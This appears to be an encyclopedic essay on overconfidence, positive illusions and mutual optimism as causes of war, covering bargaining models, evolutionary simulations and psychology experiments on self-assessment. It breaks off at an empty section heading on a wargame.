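# Positive illusions, hubris and overconfidence in leaders' decisions for war

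## What overconfidence is and how it can lead to war

Overconfidence is having more confidence in an outcome, ability or judgement than the evidence warrants. Historians and political scientists have long suspected that it helps to cause wars, because leaders who choose to fight often expect to win sooner and with fewer losses than they actually do. They disagree about whether these leaders systematically overrate their own side or only make the ordinary errors of people deciding under uncertainty. Researchers have studied the question through evolutionary models, laboratory experiments, surveys of officials, the medical histories of heads of government, the workings of small committees and the archives of 1914.

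### The war puzzle

War destroys lives and wealth on both sides, and leaders know this before the fighting starts. If two governments agreed on how a war between them would probably end, they could settle on terms that gave each side roughly what it could expect from fighting, and both would avoid the destruction. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard statement of this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He argues that an explanation of war has to show what kept the two sides from finding a bargain that both preferred to fighting, and that showing each side had something to gain from war is not enough.

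The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey had offered one answer two decades earlier in *The Causes of War* (1973), which Kirkus Reviews (1973) described as a study of every international war since 1700. Blainey treated war as "a dispute about measurements" of power. The weaker government gives way when both sides know which one it is, but when they disagree, neither gives way and the fighting settles the question. He also thought that these errors were usually optimistic. Lehmann, in *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the book's fourth edition, quotes his claim that "most nations entered wars with an unjustified degree of optimism", with the leaders on each side expecting to win.

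A review from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, quotes Blainey calling "miscalculation" "a description masquerading as an explanation". His reason was that before every war at least one side has misjudged its bargaining power. The same objection applies to calling a leader overconfident when the only evidence is that he lost, because the label then adds no information beyond the defeat itself.

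### Mutual optimism in numbers

Simple arithmetic can illustrate Fearon's version of the puzzle. Suppose A and B dispute a province worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. A war would cost each side 0.10, and the winner would take the whole province. Assume the leaders neither like nor dislike gambling, so a 50 percent chance of winning the province is worth 0.50 to them.

If both sides give A a 50 percent chance of victory, A can expect 0.50 from a war, minus 0.10 in losses from fighting, which leaves 0.40. B can also expect 0.40, so it would rather let A have any share up to 0.60 than fight. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.40 and 0.60 to war. The width of that range, 0.20, is the total loss the two sides avoid by staying at peace.

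Now suppose that A's leaders put their chance of winning at 65 percent, while B's leaders put A's chance at only 40 percent and their own at 60 percent. A will demand at least 0.55. B's leaders value war at 0.50, so they will leave A at most 0.50, and no division satisfies both sides. Each side's estimate of its own chances looks unremarkable alone, but the two add up to 125 percent. Political scientists use the term mutual optimism when two opponents' estimates of their own chances total more than 100 percent.

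The general condition follows directly. Let p be A's estimate of A's chance of winning, q be B's estimate of A's chance, and c and d be the costs of war to A and to B. A accepts nothing below p − c, and B offers nothing above q + d. No deal exists when

p − q > c + d,

that is, when the gap between the two beliefs exceeds the summed costs of fighting. With costs of 0.10 a side, the threshold is a gap of 20 percentage points.

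| A's estimate of A's chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Least that A accepts | Most that B offers | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 55% | 45% | 0.45 | 0.55 | Yes, in a narrower range |
| 65% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.50 | No |
| 75% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.60 | No |

Mild mutual optimism, as in the second row, only narrows the room for agreement. In the last row, A's error alone is large enough to rule out a deal, even if B is perfectly accurate. Beliefs about cost matter as much as beliefs about victory. If each side expected a quick war that cost it only 0.02, a gap of five points would be enough to prevent a deal. Costs are measured against the value of the prize, so the more leaders think is at stake, the less optimism it takes to rule out a deal.

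Fearon lists three possible reasons why two governments might hold such different estimates. Emotion may bias leaders, who come to believe their own rhetoric about their soldiers' courage. The problem may be so complex that competent analysts reach different answers. Or each side may hold private information, such as its war plans or the true state of its army. Only private information is compatible with strict rationality, and even then a rational leader should wonder what the other side knows that makes it so willing to fight. Governments could in principle share their information, but each has reasons to exaggerate its strength or hide it.

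Mutual optimism does not prove bias, because differences in information can produce it. War can also occur without mutual optimism. Fearon points out, against Blainey, that two states can agree entirely on who would win and still fight if one misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer over the issue.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for three different errors, and many assumed that all three had the same cause. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), the psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy distinguished them. Overestimation is thinking that one's ability, performance or chance of success is greater than it is. A student who believes he got five answers right when he got three has overestimated his score. Overplacement is wrongly ranking oneself above others, as when a student thinks her score was the best in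 a class where half the others beat her. Overprecision is being too certain that one's judgement is right, whatever the judgement is about.

Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision can all occur in a war council. A general who thinks his army can mobilise in ten days, when it needs twenty, overestimates it. A colleague who judges the army accurately but underrates the enemy's shows overplacement. A minister who is 95 percent sure that the war will end by winter, when the evidence supports only 60 percent, is overprecise. Overprecision can also make war less likely, since a minister who is far too sure of defeat may concede more than he needs to.

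Moore and Healy tested how overestimation, which is thinking you did better than you did, relates to overplacement, which is ranking yourself too high relative to others. They gave 82 students 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, some easy and some very hard, and asked them to estimate their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the hard quizzes, where the average score was 0.71, students overestimated their own score by 0.79 points but placed themselves too low relative to the other person by 1.36 points. On the easy quizzes the pattern reversed, and students underestimated their own score by 0.22 points but placed themselves too high by 0.48. Quizzes that produced more overestimation tended to produce less overplacement (a correlation of −0.64 across the 18 quizzes).

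One explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. They therefore rely partly on their prior expectations when guessing how well they did, and rely on them more when guessing about others. When a quiz is harder than expected, they guess too high a score for themselves and an even higher one for everyone else.

Evidence of one kind of overconfidence is not evidence of another. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, gives the example of drivers who believe they are better than average, which does not show that overconfidence led an executive into a disastrous merger. Likewise, laboratory evidence of one kind of overconfidence does not show that leaders have another kind when they decide on war. The outcome of a war depends on relative strength, and a person who overestimates his own performance on a hard task may at the same time underrate himself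 against a rival.

Unlike the other forms of overconfidence, overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty in the experiment. Moore and Healy used the probabilities that students assigned to possible scores to calculate a range that each student was about 90 percent confident contained the true score. The range contained the true score 73.1 percent of the time. Before students had seen the quiz, when they knew least, the figure was only 55.1 percent. A leader considering a war that has not begun is arguably closer to the position of students who had not seen the quiz, though a trivia quiz played for a few dollars differs greatly from a decision about war.

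Overprecision can also hinder bargaining. A leader who recognises his own uncertainty would treat an opponent's readiness to fight as a reason to revise his estimate. One who is too sure of his estimate will dismiss that readiness as bluff or folly, so the gap between the two sides' beliefs will remain.

The errors are hard to tell apart in a historical record. A leader who gives himself a 90 percent chance of victory when the evidence supports 60 is both overestimating his prospects and too certain of his judgement, and the two errors cannot be separated using a single number. Moore and Healy make the same criticism of the most common laboratory method, in which people answer two-choice questions and say how sure they are of each answer.

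### Positive illusions and Johnson's thesis

The idea that such errors are a normal part of human psychology owes much to Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown. In *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), they challenged the view that mental health requires accurate perception. They described three common biases, which they called positive illusions: an inflated view of oneself, an exaggerated sense of control over events, and unrealistic optimism about one's future. They argued that these illusions seem to help people be happy and care about others. In *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited* (1994), a reply to critics, they repeated their claim that most people have these illusions.

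The political scientist Dominic Johnson applied the idea to war in *Overconfidence and War* (2004), which remains the main statement of the thesis. He argues that states are no more rational than people, and that positive illusions lead governments to fight against unreasonable odds. He suggests that natural selection may have favoured this tendency, and he traces it through the First World War, Vietnam, the Munich crisis and the Cuban missile crisis. Johnson denies that leaders judge their own strength rationally, whereas Fearon assumes rational leaders and asks how they could fail to find a bargain.

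Each of the three illusions can make war look more worthwhile to leaders. An inflated view of their own side raises their estimate of the chance of victory. A false sense of control lowers the losses they expect, because leaders who think they can stop a war whenever they like will not plan for a long one. Optimism about the future can have both effects.

Johnson restated the argument after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), a commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. He writes that states "systematically overestimate their power". In support, he quotes the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's conclusion that some false optimism about relative power preceded every major war since 1740. He infers that such a regular pattern must have a common and persistent cause.

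That inference is weaker than it looks, because fallible governments with no bias would also be too optimistic on the eve of war. Suppose, in the example of A and B, that A's true chance is 50 percent. Each government's estimate of that chance is off by 15 points, too high or too low with equal likelihood and independently of the other's. A's estimate exceeds B's by more than 20 points, which rules out a deal, only when A guesses 65 percent and B guesses 35. One dispute in four would therefore end in war, and both sides would have been too optimistic before every one of those wars. Supporting the word "systematically" requires evidence that estimates also lean upwards in disputes that ended peacefully, or among officials who are not about to fight anyone.

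In the same commentary, Johnson also describes a bias opposite to overconfidence, a "negativity bias" that makes states exaggerate the number and severity of the threats around them. He reconciles the two by saying that people are too positive about themselves and too negative about others and the outside world. The combination is dangerous, in his view, because a government then sees more enemies than it has and thinks it can beat them. This argument requires leaders to exaggerate the enemy's hostility but not its fighting strength, because a leader who exaggerated both would have a reason to be cautious.

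### Judging a past decision

To show that a leader was overconfident, a historian needs a record, made before the outcome was known, of what the leader expected, and an account of what the evidence available at the time warranted. The leader was overconfident to the extent that his expectations were more optimistic than the evidence justified. Defeat alone does not establish this. A leader who goes to war with a 30 percent chance of winning will lose seven times in ten, but he may still have been right to fight. In the example above, such a war is worth 0.20 to A, which is more than a settlement that leaves A with 0.10. A leader who won may also have been overconfident, if he was certain of winning what was really an even contest.

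Overconfidence is straightforward to check when someone has made many forecasts. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so events given a 70 percent chance should happen about 70 percent of the time. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that did not as 0. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. If seven of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each a 70 percent chance scores 0.21, while one who gave each a 90 percent chance scores 0.25, the same as the person who always says 50 percent.

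No leader starts enough wars for this kind of scoring, so historians have to reconstruct case by case what evidence a leader had and what the leader believed. Public speeches are poor evidence of belief, because a government that hopes for concessions has good reason to sound more confident than it is. Minutes and private letters are better, although a minister who wants a war may exaggerate its prospects to colleagues too.

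Both sides' estimates of their chances survive from the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. According to Fearon, Russian leaders thought that they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff told the council that decided on war that the odds were even, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan won, and RSIS's commentary treats the Russian defeats as a sign of "striking" overconfidence. Johnson adds there that Japan had the better navy and far more soldiers. But most European observers had shared Russia's opinion, and they had no national pride at stake. Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved, whereas among the Europeans only the British, who were Japan's allies, had a good view of that army. Russia's leaders were plainly wrong, and their near-certainty about a largely untested opponent also looks like overprecision.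 The estimates do not show, however, whether they overrated Russia because it was their own country.

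## Evolutionary models of overconfidence

Johnson suggests that natural selection favoured positive illusions. If so, a false belief must sometimes have left its holder better off than a true one. This needs explaining, because an animal that misjudges its own strength should pick fights it loses, and selection should remove the error. Biologists and political scientists have proposed several ways this could happen. In some, the belief changes how a fight goes or how the opponent behaves. In others, it changes only which fights a person enters.

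### Resolve and bluff

In 1999 the primatologist Richard Wrangham asked whether military incompetence might be adaptive, meaning that it helped people to survive and reproduce. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) summarises two advantages that he and others proposed. One is resolve. Fighters who expect to win hold out longer, which may help them win. To the extent that it does, their belief is partly true. Suppose a war band has an even chance of winning but believes its chance is 70 percent. If that belief makes it fight hard enough to raise its real chance to 60 percent, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points, not 20.

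The other advantage of overconfidence is that it helps people bluff. An opponent who thinks he faces a stronger rival may back down. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argued that people bluff better when they have first deceived themselves, because someone who sincerely believes an exaggeration won't show the signs of lying that might give him away.

However, opponents would gain by learning to discount such displays. Johnson and Fowler (2011), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, acknowledge that many biologists consider bluffing unstable for this reason, but argue that it can persist where strength is hard to judge and testing a bluff is dangerous, as it is among animals that can badly injure each other.

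War is also hard to explain by bluffing, because a successful bluff prevents it. In the bargaining example, if B believes A's bluff, both sides raise their estimates of A's chance of winning, so the gap between the estimates need not widen and B offers more. The risk of war rises when A believes the bluff and B does not.

### Unequal costs of error

Another evolutionary explanation is error management theory, which the psychologists Haselton and Nettle present in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006). If one of two possible mistakes regularly did our ancestors more harm than the other, selection would have favoured a bias towards the less harmful mistake. Engineers set smoke alarms to go off too easily for the same reason, because a false alarm over burnt toast does far less harm than a missed fire. When our ancestors competed for a prize, too much confidence could lead them into a fight they would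 lose, while too little could make them give up a prize they would have won. Optimism would have been the better error where prizes were large and fights did little harm.

The same theory predicts pessimism where optimism would be the more harmful error, as when people mistake sticks for snakes. *The evolution of error*, a review by Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), cites the political psychologist Philip Tetlock, who argued in 1998 that exaggerating other states' aggressive intentions is a better mistake than wrongly assuming those states are harmless. That fits Johnson's view that governments overrate both themselves and the threats around them. But because the theory allows for either optimism or pessimism, it predicts little about a particular decision until someone has independently measured how much harm each error would do. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson argues that the theory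 is hard to reconcile with existing data on optimism, and that some of the evidence counts against it.

### The Johnson–Fowler model

Johnson and the political scientist James Fowler tested the idea with a mathematical model published in *Nature*. Two individuals meet over a resource worth r, and each decides whether to claim it. If only one claims it, that one takes the resource without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses an amount c, and the stronger one takes the resource. If neither does, neither gains anything.

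With perfect information the weaker individual would always give way and nobody would fight. Johnson and Fowler therefore assume that each one misjudges its rival. In the simpler version of the model the error has a fixed size, ε, and each individual is equally likely to see its rival as too strong or too weak by that amount. Each also adds a bias, k, to its view of its own strength. An individual with a positive k is overconfident, one with a negative k is underconfident, and one with a k of zero sees itself accurately. Individual i claims the resource if it thinks it is the stronger, that is, if

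own strength + k > rival's strength + error.

Its average payoff is

P(win a fight) × (r − c) − P(lose a fight) × c + P(take the resource unopposed) × r.

The bias affects only whether an individual claims the resource. It does not make anyone fight harder, and rivals cannot detect it, so the model leaves out resolve and bluffing. Individuals with higher payoffs leave more copies of themselves. Johnson and Fowler looked for the values of k that no newcomer with a different value could displace.

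To see how a false belief can pay, compare an unbiased individual with one whose bias equals ε. They act differently in only two situations:

- The rival is slightly weaker but looks stronger. The unbiased individual backs down, while the overconfident one claims and gets the resource. The rival also claims half the time, so the average gain is r − c/2.
- The rival is stronger by between ε and 2ε but looks less formidable than it is. The unbiased individual still backs down. The overconfident one claims, meets a rival that also claims, and loses c.

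If the two situations are equally common, the bias is beneficial when r − c/2 > c, or r > 3c/2. A bias larger than ε brings no further gain, because it only adds fights against stronger rivals.

Johnson and Fowler's full analysis gives the same threshold. When r/c is above 3/2, the only stable population is one where everybody is overconfident by exactly ε. They also ran simulations in which the errors followed a bell curve, which is arguably more realistic, and the threshold fell to about 0.7.

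| Ratio of r to c | Errors of one fixed size | Errors of varying size |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3/2 | All overconfident | All overconfident |
| 0.7 to 3/2 | A mix of overconfident and underconfident, or all unbiased if errors are small | All overconfident |
| 1/3 to 0.7 | The same as in the row above | All underconfident |
| Below 1/3 | All underconfident, or in some cases a mix of unbiased and very underconfident | All underconfident |

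The threshold of 0.7 stayed the same when three individuals competed instead of two. It fell when fighting had a lower cost for winners than for losers, to about 0.45 when the winner's cost was a fifth of the loser's. When errors varied in size, accurate self-assessment was stable only at the single point where benefits and costs balanced. The bias also grew with uncertainty, whether the ratio favoured overconfidence or underconfidence.

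An example with ordinary probabilities shows where the gain comes from. Suppose someone has a 40 percent chance of winning a fight, the prize is worth 4, a fight costs 1, and the rival claims the prize half the time. Claiming it is worth, on average,

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 4 − 1) = 2.3.

Claiming pays even though this person would probably lose a fight, and 2.0 of the 2.3 comes from the occasions when the rival stays away. Someone who knew he was the weaker and followed the model's rule would hold back and get nothing. Now suppose that a fight costs 8. Claiming is then worth

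0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 4 − 8) = −1.2,

and the person who knows he is weaker does better by staying out. With these chances, claiming stops paying once a fight costs more than 5.6.

The model therefore predicts overconfidence only where prizes are large relative to the losses from fighting, and underconfidence where they are not. It can explain a general human bias only if most contests in our evolutionary past had prizes that large. Johnson and Fowler state this condition but do not measure whether it held.

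### Does the bias only repair a crude rule?

Individuals in the model decide whether to claim only by whether they think they are the stronger, ignoring the value of the prize (r) and the harm from a fight (c). An individual that judged its chances accurately and also weighed r and c would claim in the first example, where c is low and claiming is worth 2.3, but not in the second, where c is high and claiming loses 1.2. It would do as well as the overconfident individual in the first example and better in the second.

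The same is true in the model. Suppose an individual's rival looks stronger by less than ε. If the rival is in fact weaker, claiming is worth r − c/2 on average, and if it is in fact stronger, claiming loses c. When the two cases are equally likely, claiming is worth r/2 − 3c/4, which is positive when r/c is above 3/2. An accurate individual who could work this out would start claiming at the same ratio as the overconfident one. Johnson and Fowler accept the general point. They write that their rule makes individuals behave as if they had calculated the expected outcome of a risky choice, and they see the bias as a short cut to the same result.

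In *Selection for Positive Illusions*, a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*, the economist Matthijs van Veelen and the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak (2011) described two ways a brain could produce the winning behaviour. One combines an inflated view of your own strength with a simple rule, to fight only when you think you are stronger. The other combines an accurate view with a better rule, which sometimes recommends fighting opponents who seem slightly stronger. They left the question of which describes people to later research.

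The model cannot settle that question, because its payoffs depend only on what individuals do. An individual who adds k to their own strength and claims if the total is greater than the rival's behaves exactly like one who sees themselves accurately and claims unless the rival looks more than k stronger. Selection in the model favours a willingness to claim against rivals who look somewhat stronger, which can be interpreted equally well as a false belief or as boldness.

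McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, had already raised this problem for error management theory as a whole. They argued that if the theory explains only why people act as though they were biased, it reduces to a version of expected utility theory, the standard account of how a rational person weighs risks. It adds something new only if people's beliefs actually depart from what the evidence supports, which requires some limit on the brain's ability to form accurate beliefs.

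Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, judged the proposals about conflict and self-deception "still lacking in crucial regards". They distinguish biases in belief, which can be optimal, from biases in outcome, which are not. They want evolutionary theorists to study the mechanisms that produce decisions and how their limits evolved. They warn that evidence will be hard to collect because only the person who holds a biased belief experiences it.

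Without answering Marshall and colleagues point by point, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues addressed the same problem in the same issue of *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*. They accept that an animal could manage its errors without any false beliefs if it could accurately estimate how likely each outcome was and how much harm it would do. A pedestrian who knows what a car would do to him can look carefully before crossing without exaggerating the chance that one is coming. But they argue that brains rarely have good information about harms and probabilities, and that processing it takes effort and introduces further mistakes. A bias may have required less effort, allowed faster action and been easier to evolve from what the brain already had. Selection can also preserve a workable solution when every path to a better one requires an intermediate stage that is worse.

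These are good reasons to think that selection might have produced a bias rather than a more exact rule, but the Johnson–Fowler model does not test them. Its competitors differ only in k, and none weighs r against c, so the model assumes the crude rule instead of showing that it would evolve. The argument from speed and effort is also much stronger for a man who meets a rival at a waterhole than for a cabinet that has weeks to decide and a general staff to do the calculations.

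### A model of warring states

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman studied overconfidence in states rather than individuals, using an agent-based model, a simulation in which many independent actors follow fixed rules. The world is a grid of 900 provinces, initially divided among 50 states. Each state judges its own strength by multiplying its resources by a confidence factor, α, so a state with an α of 2 thinks it is twice as strong as it is. All states see their neighbours' resources accurately. At the start the median α is 1, so the typical state has no bias.

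In every round, each state collects resources from its provinces and estimates its chance of beating each neighbour. It attacks the neighbour against which its estimated chance is highest, if that chance is above a set threshold, normally 50 percent. A state fighting on several fronts divides its resources among them. Real resources, with some luck, decide each war, and the winner takes one province. Provinces that lose their capital, or are cut off from it, become new states and inherit the old state's confidence factor.

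Overconfident states came to dominate under these rules, even though the extra wars they started were against opponents stronger than themselves. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman varied the size and shape of the grid, the number of states, the role of luck in war and the initial spread of confidence, and ran every combination 50 times. The median confidence factor at the end was above 1 in every combination, ranging from 1.05 to 3.09 and averaging 1.6. Moderately overconfident states did best, and extremely confident ones did poorly.

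One of the three reasons they give is a "lottery effect": overconfident states fight more wars, so some of them win several in a row by luck, grow, and become hard to beat. Suppose that 1,000 states each fight five wars with a 40 percent chance of winning each. About ten will win all five, while a state that never attacks cannot grow by conquest. Van Veelen and Nowak make a similar point about roulette, where people who overrate their skill lose money on average but still include the biggest winners. Overconfidence can therefore become common among surviving states even if it ruins most of the states that have it. A historian who studied only successful empires would also judge boldness far too favourably.

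Another reason is that aggressors attack the same weak neighbour. The victim has to split its forces, so each attacker's chance of winning is better than it looked. States in the model do not anticipate this, so an unbiased state tends to underrate its chances against a neighbour that others are also attacking.

The remaining reason is that the attack threshold may be too high. If states attack only when they see at least a 70 percent chance of success, an unbiased state passes up wars it would win 60 percent of the time, while an overconfident state fights some of them. If the threshold is below 50 percent, underconfident states do best. Here too the value of the bias depends on the decision rule, since a state with a sensible threshold would benefit less from misjudging its strength.

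In all of the combinations just described, fighting itself destroys nothing and the loser gives up only a province. When Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman made each side lose resources in proportion to what its opponent had put into the fight, the advantage of overconfidence shrank as the losses grew, and overconfident states prevailed only while the losses were fairly small. They expect the advantage to last longer if states demand better odds before attacking, or if the prize is worth more to the winner than to the loser. The model also has no defensive alliances, which they acknowledge could protect weak states and reduce the gains from aggression.

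### From small contests to mass armies

Both models show that overconfidence could spread under certain conditions, but they contain no data about real leaders and so do not show that the people who decide on war are overconfident. Showing that requires evidence about people, such as the wargame experiments that Johnson and others have run.

The gains may also not carry over from small contests to wars between modern states. Most of the payoff in the first worked example came from cases where the rival stayed away. A government that invades its neighbour can seldom count on that, because the neighbour already holds the land and usually has an army to defend it. If the rival always fights, the value of claiming the prize in that example falls from 2.3 to 0.6, and the highest cost of fighting at which a claim is still worthwhile falls from 5.6 to 1.6.

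Modern wars are also extremely costly, and Johnson and Fowler's own model favours underconfidence when costs are high relative to the prize. They respond that people may have inherited overconfidence from a time when fighting was beneficial, and still have it although it now does harm. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman likewise think overconfidence probably no longer benefits states, because the domestic, international and economic costs of war are growing. This position is coherent, but it means the models explain only where the bias might have come from. It remains open whether modern leaders have the bias and whether it is strong enough to affect a decision for war.

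The argument from inheritance is also hard to reconcile with another of Johnson and Fowler's suggestions, that overconfidence can spread quickly through imitation and learning. If states can learn boldness from successful conquerors, they should also be able to learn caution from ruined ones. Perhaps they learn slowly, because a government starts few wars and can blame a defeat on bad luck or bad generals. Even so, a learned bias would be easier to correct than one fixed by natural selection.

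Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman also point out that political leaders often enjoy the spoils of war without bearing its costs. For such a leader, r may be large relative to c even when the country as a whole stands to lose. But that leader could choose war without being overconfident, because he could judge the odds accurately, see that his country will probably suffer, and still expect to gain himself.

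## Experiments on self-assessment and simulated conflict

Most evidence on whether people overrate themselves comes from psychologists who asked volunteers how they compare with others. Johnson and his collaborators went further by putting volunteers in charge of imaginary countries and recording who attacked.

### How people rate themselves

Taylor and Brown based their account of positive illusions on studies of everyday judgement. People in these studies remembered their successes better than their failures, described themselves in mostly flattering terms, and thought good things were more likely to happen to them than to others. Mildly depressed people gave more balanced answers, which is one reason Taylor and Brown linked the illusions to mental health.

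They also cited work on the illusion of control, the belief that one can influence chance events. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported an experiment in which office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some picked their own ticket and others took the one the seller gave them. When the seller later asked to buy the tickets back, those who had picked their own wanted more than four times as much as the others, although picking a ticket doesn't improve its odds. A government does have some control over a war, so we can't infer from the lottery how much a cabinet would overestimate its control.

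The psychologists Randall Colvin and Jack Block challenged Taylor and Brown in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental Health?* (1994). They argued that many of the studies had no independent measure of what a person was really like, so they could not tell an inflated self-image from a deserved one. They also objected to treating people's reports of their own happiness as proof of mental health, and concluded that the link between illusions and mental health was unproven. Whether illusions are healthy matters little for the causes of war, but the first objection matters more, because without an independent measure it is hard to show that the illusions exist.

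Many researchers have tried to avoid this problem by asking people to compare themselves with an average peer. If the typical person claims to be better than average, the group as a whole seems to overrate itself, a pattern psychologists call the better-than-average effect. In a survey of about a million American students who took the SAT, a college entrance test, in 1976–77, 60 percent rated themselves above average in athletic ability, 70 percent in leadership and 85 percent in getting along with others.

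Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, pooled 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants. On average, participants rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above the scale point for an average person, which psychologists would call a large effect. The effect was still 0.50 under the harshest assumption they made about how strongly journals favor positive results.

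The effect was weaker for abilities (0.51), which matter most for war, than for personality traits (0.89). Under the harshest assumption about publication bias, the figure for abilities fell to 0.09. In 11 studies that tested both groups, the effect was larger among people of European descent (0.98) than among East Asians (0.40). But in the three studies that compared them on traits collectivist cultures value, both groups rated themselves about equally highly, so people may flatter themselves mainly about the qualities their own society admires.

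Members of a group can overrate themselves on average and still have a good idea of who is better than whom, but in practice their knowledge is limited. Zell and a colleague had earlier combined 22 meta-analyses and found a correlation of only 0.29 between people's ratings of their own abilities and objective measures of their performance.

### The reversal on hard tasks

In 1999 the psychologist Justin Kruger asked students to rank themselves against their classmates on eight abilities. A separate group had rated their own skill at each one, and Kruger reversed these ratings to measure difficulty. Since the true average is 50, a figure above 50 in the last column means students as a group ranked themselves too high.

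| Ability | Difficulty, from 1 to 10 | Average percentile students gave themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Using a computer mouse | 3.1 | 58.8 |
| Driving | 3.6 | 65.4 |
| Riding a bicycle | 3.9 | 64.0 |
| Saving money | 4.3 | 61.5 |
| Telling jokes | 6.1 | 46.5 |
| Playing chess | 7.1 | 27.8 |
| Juggling | 8.3 | 26.5 |
| Computer programming | 8.7 | 24.8 |

In *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022) published their hypotheses in advance, repeated the study with 756 American online workers and found the same pattern. They also asked some participants to rank themselves on easier or harder versions of the same abilities, such as juggling two balls or four. People ranked themselves higher on the easier versions and lower on the harder ones. In seven samples that Zell and colleagues could compare directly, the effect was 1.10 for easy abilities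 and −0.52 for hard ones.

Kruger argued that the reversal occurs because people think mainly about their own ability and overlook everyone else's. A student who plays chess badly concludes that he is worse than his classmates, although most of them play badly too. Moore and Healy, whose quizzes produced the same reversal, attributed it to people having poorer information about others than about themselves.

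If governments compare armies as Kruger's students compared themselves, a state with an impressive army will be overconfident, ranking it above the enemy's without looking closely at the enemy. A state that knows its army is in poor condition will be too timid, even against an enemy whose army is in the same condition. Planning a war is hard by most standards, so these results predict overplacement only among leaders who expect the war to be easy.

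### When most people can reasonably claim to be above average

*Apparent Overconfidence*, by the economists Benoît and Dubra (2011), showed that 60 percent of a group can claim to be better than its median member even if everyone reasons perfectly about imperfect evidence. Such a result therefore doesn't prove that anyone is misjudging themselves, because a person's ranking conveys only part of what that person believes.

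Their 2007 working paper, *Overconfidence?*, had illustrated the point with 300 hypothetical drivers, of whom 100 are good, 100 middling and 100 bad. Over a year, a good driver has no chance of an accident, a middling one has a 40 percent chance and a bad one has an 80 percent chance. No driver knows at the start which type he is. After a year, all 100 good drivers, 60 of the middling ones and 20 of the bad ones have had no accident, a total of 180, or 60 percent.

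Each of the 180 drivers who had no accidents should now put his chance of being a good driver at 100 in 180, or 56 percent. His chance of an accident in the coming year is 22 percent, against 40 percent for drivers as a whole. On this evidence, all 180 are right to call themselves better than average, and the 120 who had accidents should rate themselves below average. Added up, everyone's beliefs match the true mixture of drivers exactly, so nobody has reasoned badly even though 60 percent claim to be above average.

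Such reasoning does not justify all high self-ratings. Suppose that everyone who claims to be in the top fifth means that he is probably there. If these people judge their evidence correctly, at least half of them are in the top fifth. Only 20 percent of the group can be there, so at most 40 percent can reasonably make the claim. The same rule puts no limit on claims to be in the top half, because doubling 50 percent gives 100.

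Benoît and Dubra used this limit to reinterpret a much-cited survey of drivers that Ola Svenson published in 1981. Among his Swedish students, 77 percent ranked themselves as safer than the median driver in the room, and 66 percent put themselves in the top 40 percent. Up to 80 percent of rational drivers could place themselves in the top 40 percent, so the Swedish answers do not prove overconfidence. Among his American students, 46 percent placed themselves in the top 20 percent for skill, which exceeds the limit of 40 percent by 6 percentage points. The usual reading, which compares 46 percent with 20 percent, would put the excess at 26 points.

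Similarly, two states that each won their last war can both reasonably rate their forces above average. But when they face each other, either government makes an error if it considers only its own victory and not the other's.

### Tests with money at stake

*Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013) reports experiments that could separate reasonable confidence from overconfidence, which most surveys cannot do. In one, 129 people at Carnegie Mellon University saw sample questions from an easy quiz, then chose whether to try to win $10 by betting on their own score or on drawing a blue chip from a bag with known odds.

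When the bag offered a 50 percent chance of winning, 74 percent preferred to bet that they would score in the top half. A rational group could make the same choice, even though it looks like overconfidence. Many of these people were far from certain, since about a fifth of them switched to the bag when it offered 60 percent. The other bets allowed stricter tests of overconfidence.

| Bet on own score | Alternative | Share who bet on themselves | Most a rational group could reach | Share of these who succeeded | Least a rational group could reach |
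|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 60% chance | 64.3% | 83.3% | 54.9% | 60% |
| Top 30% | 50% chance | 51.9% | 60% | 32.8% | 50% |

The number of people who bet on themselves stayed within the rational limits in both rows, but the success rates in one row indicate overconfidence. People who bet on placing in the top 30 percent instead of taking an even chance should have succeeded at least half the time, but only a third did. A shortfall that large would occur by luck less than 1 percent of the time. The shortfall in the other row could easily be luck.

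In another experiment, 74 students stated their chance of finishing in the top half. Accurate answers would have averaged 50 percent, or just under 52 because of rounding, but the average was 67.2. The error came from students of middling ability. Those who answered all five practice questions correctly gave themselves a 71 percent chance, and 71 percent of them succeeded. Those who got three or four right gave themselves nearly as good a chance, but only about 40 percent succeeded.

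This is good evidence of overplacement, because Benoît and Dubra's objection to earlier work does not apply to it. However, the quizzes were easy, and people in other studies also ranked themselves too high on easy quizzes. The stakes were also small. In the second experiment, a student who overstated his chance by 30 percentage points lost less than 54 cents on average, and some people may enjoy backing themselves. In the first experiment, Benoît and colleagues also told some participants that the quiz measured intelligence and that intelligent people earn more and live longer. They expected this to make people more willing to bet on themselves, but it did not, though the participants who read it scored worse.

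### The diamond wargame

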